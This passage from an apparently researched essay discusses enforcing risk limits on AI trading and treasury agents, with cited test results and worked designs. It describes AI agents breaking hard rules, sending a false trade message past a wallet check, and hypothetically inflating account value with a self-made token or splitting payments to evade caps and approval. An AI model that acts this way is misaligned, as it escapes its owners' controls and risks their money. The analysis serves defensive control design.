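A policy engine can enforce a rule only if it can decide each case from reliable data. The 15 per cent limit on a single asset is a good candidate for enforcement. On 5 May, GPT-5.4 noted that SOL made up about 13.66 per cent of its account and concluded that buying another $600 would keep it below 15 per cent. The account was worth roughly $10,000, so the purchase would bring the share to more than 19 per cent, which a few lines of code would have detected.

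The text of the R0 rules promised that a risk engine would reject orders that broke some of them. Zhao and colleagues' account of how the agents ran describes only instructions to the model and a program that scored the results. The models met all the hard rules in the following shares of decision rounds:

| Model | Rounds that met every hard rule |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88% |
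| Grok 4.20 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% |
| Qwen3-Max | 61% |

These figures somewhat understate how well the models obeyed, because a round also failed if price changes had already pushed the account outside a limit, even when the model corrected the problem. On 1 May, DeepSeek found its cash just below the required 10 per cent and its ether just above the 15 per cent limit. It fixed both by selling $60 of ether, but the round still counted as a failure. Newer models may also do better, but a rule that an agent breaks in one round out of ten is too weak to serve as a hard limit.

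The rule itself also has a gap, because a price change can push a holding over the limit. Qwen3-Max put exactly 15 per cent of its account into ether, and a price rise took the share to 15.69 per cent. The model wrote that the rules did not cover this case. A gate can block further purchases but cannot prevent price changes, so the owner has to decide in advance whether such an excess requires a sale.

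Even simple arithmetic gives wrong results when the data are late. Zhao and colleagues excluded one run in which the account display lagged behind the trades. Gemini 3.1 Pro made a trade, the display showed no change in its holdings, and the model repeated the trade several times. A policy engine using the same display would have approved every repeat. The engine should keep its own count of approved orders, including those that have not yet appeared in the account. Alqithami's checklist also covers stale and manipulated prices, and includes using several independent connections to the blockchain.

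Enforcement also requires that the agent has no way around the check. The wallet check in the ten-agent market could stop a sale but not a false message about a sale, and the message influenced another trader. An owner can test for this by listing every key, account and tool the agent can use and attempting a forbidden action through each one.

The agent must not be able to change the limit, even indirectly. Many limits are a percentage of the account's value, so an agent that can inflate that value can raise the limit. Suppose an agent may spend up to 20 per cent of its account on one order. It could create a token, trade a few units at a high price and value the rest at that price. Li and colleagues' simulator guarded against a similar problem in its scores by capping the value of such tokens according to how much money was in their trading pools. A fixed dollar limit avoids the problem,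 but the owner has to update it as the account grows.

### When a refusal does harm

The remaining condition for enforcement is that doing nothing must be safe. This usually holds for supplier payments, since a supplier can wait a day. It often fails for the treasury agents that Gong describes, whose routine work includes hedging and responding to margin calls.

Suppose a company holds $1 million of ether, and its agent expects the price to fall. The agent tries to sell $600,000 of ether futures, which would gain value if the price dropped, but a daily cap of $500,000 on the notional value of futures orders blocks the hedge. If ether then falls by 8 per cent, the company loses $80,000 instead of the $32,000 it would have lost with the hedge. The hedge was blocked as if it added risk because the cap is based only on the size of the order, without accounting for the ether already in the account.

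A better rule would compare the company's net exposure before and after the order. The hedge lowers that exposure from $1 million to $400,000, so the engine should permit the order. The exemption should cover only futures on the same asset, up to the amount the company holds. Bitcoin futures might not move with ether, and any short futures position can require more collateral if the price rises.

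A blocked loan repayment is easier to put right. Suppose the company owes $60,000, and its lender will liquidate the loan if the debt exceeds 80 per cent of the collateral's value. The collateral has fallen from $100,000 to $76,000, so liquidation is very close. The agent proposes to repay $20,000, but a daily spending cap allows only $5,000:

| Repayment | Remaining debt | Further fall that triggers liquidation |
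|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | 1% |
| $5,000, under the cap | $55,000 | 10% |
| $20,000, as proposed | $40,000 | 34% |

The cap is meant to stop money from leaving the company, but each dollar repaid here would have reduced the company's own debt by a dollar. The engine can safely exempt repayments to an approved lender, up to the amount owed. It must check whose debt the payment reduces, because some lending contracts let one account repay another's loan. Withdrawals of collateral released by the repayment should remain under the cap.

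Emergency stops also need careful design, because halting all trading can keep an agent from closing a losing position. One of the R0 rules in Zhao and colleagues' test cancels all open orders and suspends trading when an account has lost 5 per cent in a day. With the permitted leverage of five, a $10,000 account can hold a $50,000 position, and a 1 per cent price fall is enough to trigger the rule. The agent then cannot close the position, and any order that would have closed it automatically has been cancelled. A further fall of 5 per cent would cost about $2,500. A safer rule would block trades that add risk but let the agent reduce its positions.

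The gates in *TradeGauntlet* always allowed cancellations, but when an agent cancelled too often, they rejected all new orders. The paper mentions no exception for orders that reduce a position. Coinbase's caps are better in this respect because they do not apply when an agent closes a position.

### Limits that make many firms sell at once

A limit can protect each firm that uses it and still harm the firms as a group. Suppose ten funds each have $10 million of their own and borrow $30 million to hold $40 million of the same token, which puts each fund exactly at its leverage limit of four.

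1. The token falls by 5 per cent. Each fund now holds $38 million of the token and has $8 million of its own money left, so its leverage is 4.75.
2. Each fund must sell $6 million to return to four. Together they sell $60 million.
3. If those sales push the price down by another 3 per cent, every fund is over its limit again and must sell a further $2.9 million.

One fund selling $6 million might hardly have moved the price. The harm comes from a limit that forces sales rather than one that only blocks purchases. The R0 tier had both kinds. It blocked orders that would take leverage above five, and it liquidated the riskiest positions when an account's margin fell below 10 per cent. Limits that only block purchases can also deepen a fall, because they remove many buyers at once.

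In none of the cases did AI agents sell together because of a shared limit, but some of the conditions for it exist. Barton and colleagues report that in DX Terminal Pro, the average overlap between two vaults' holdings rose from 0.30 to 0.47 during the run, where 1 means identical holdings. In a test before the launch, agents misread how one token worked and placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours after its price crashed, although its holders were due compensation. A shared limit could cause the same rush even if every agent understood the situation.

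According to Gong, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has warned that AI could increase correlations between markets. Gong also cites a UK survey in which the three largest suppliers accounted for 44 per cent of the AI model providers that financial firms named.

Funds can reduce the danger by setting different thresholds and selling gradually. But a fund that sells slowly stays exposed for longer, so each fund has a reason to sell first. An exchange or supervisor that sees all the funds is better placed to solve this problem than the owner of any one agent.

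### When to stop relying on the operator

A further condition for trust-minimised enforcement is that the company running the limit poses a material risk, and that this risk outweighs what the owner gives up by removing the company. A company can correct a badly set limit within hours and help a customer who has lost access, but neither is possible when the limit is in a contract that nobody can change.

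The choice between a provider and a smart account can be close. Suppose an owner has $500,000 and believes that a provider has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing it all through fraud, a break-in or a faulty update. A smart account would reduce this to 0.2 per cent, the remaining risk being a flaw in its code, which saves an expected $4,000 a year. But the owner would then have a 0.5 per cent chance each year of losing the only key, at an expected cost of $2,500, and would pay $1,000 in fees and delays. On average, the smart account would leave the owner $500 a year better off. If the chance of losing the key were 0.7 per cent, the owner would be $500 worse off. These probabilities are invented, and few owners could estimate their own precisely enough to decide a case this close.

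A risk limit gives little protection if the person it is meant to restrain can raise it. For example, the manager of an investment fund might run a trading agent with other people's money and raise the agent's limit after a bad month. A contract can protect the investors by requiring their consent to any increase, or by delaying the increase long enough for them to withdraw their money.

### One agent with limits, approvals and alerts

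Which of the three kinds of control works best depends on how close the agent is to the worst outcome. Suppose a company's agent pays suppliers, invests a small reserve in volatile tokens and manages a loan. Its smart account holds $200,000, and the account's contract accepts the agent's payments only if a separate policy engine has also signed them.

| Request | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Up to $5,000 to a listed supplier, within a total of $15,000 in any 24 hours | The engine permits it, and alerts cover unusual patterns |
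| A larger payment, a new supplier or anything beyond the $15,000 total | A named person must approve it; the request lapses after an hour |
| Any payment that would take the total above $50,000 in 24 hours | The contract refuses it |
| A purchase that would take net investment in volatile tokens above $30,000 | The contract refuses it |
| Repayment of the company's own loan, up to the debt | The contract permits it outside the caps, and the owner receives an alert |
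| A token approval, new borrowing or a change to any limit | The agent's key cannot do it |

Without the $15,000 total, an agent could avoid approval by splitting a $50,000 payment into ten parts. If the agent goes wrong and the approver rejects every doubtful payment, the company can lose at most $15,000 in a day. If the approver approves everything, or an attacker controls both the agent and the policy engine, the company can lose up to $50,000.

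The rule for volatile tokens limits the money the agent has put in, minus the money it has taken out, to $30,000. The tokens cannot be worth less than zero, so the company cannot lose more than that on them. A limit on the tokens' current value would be weaker, because the agent could buy more each time their price fell.

The outer limits also make the alerts more useful by giving the owner time to respond. An attacker who could otherwise empty the account within minutes would need at least three days, so an owner who responds within a day still has most of the money. Alerts should cover repeated refusals, a sudden rise in the number of payments and spending that approaches $15,000. They should go to someone who can pause the agent without anyone else's approval.

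The number of requests needs a limit too. One model in Zhao and colleagues' test generated 1,363 nearly identical tool-call requests in a single response. An approver could not read requests at that rate. The software capped the calls and removed duplicates, but the model kept repeating the behaviour and failed to finish its work.

Zhao and colleagues' tiers fit this design fairly well. R0 and R1 rules belong in the contract or the policy engine, as long as they allow hedges and repayments. Most R2 preferences belong in the prompt, with alerts to the owner when the agent departs from them. Zhao and colleagues' test had no approval step between the hard limits and the preferences, so the model had to resolve every doubtful case itself.

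Gong's *Agent-to-Agent Finance* is closer to the combined design. Gong would automate small payments for pre-approved services and send a case to a person when it involves a new counterparty, an unusual amount, a change in permissions or a high-impact trade. The agent would be paused or lose its authority after a severe anomaly. Gong proposes this arrangement on general grounds and does not test it.

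Gong would also send an action to a person when the agent's confidence is low, and might do so when its confidence is suspiciously high in an unclear situation, because an attacker can make an agent appear certain. Using confidence this way is useful as long as it can only add approval requirements. If high confidence let a payment skip the approver, the agent would in effect be setting its own limit.
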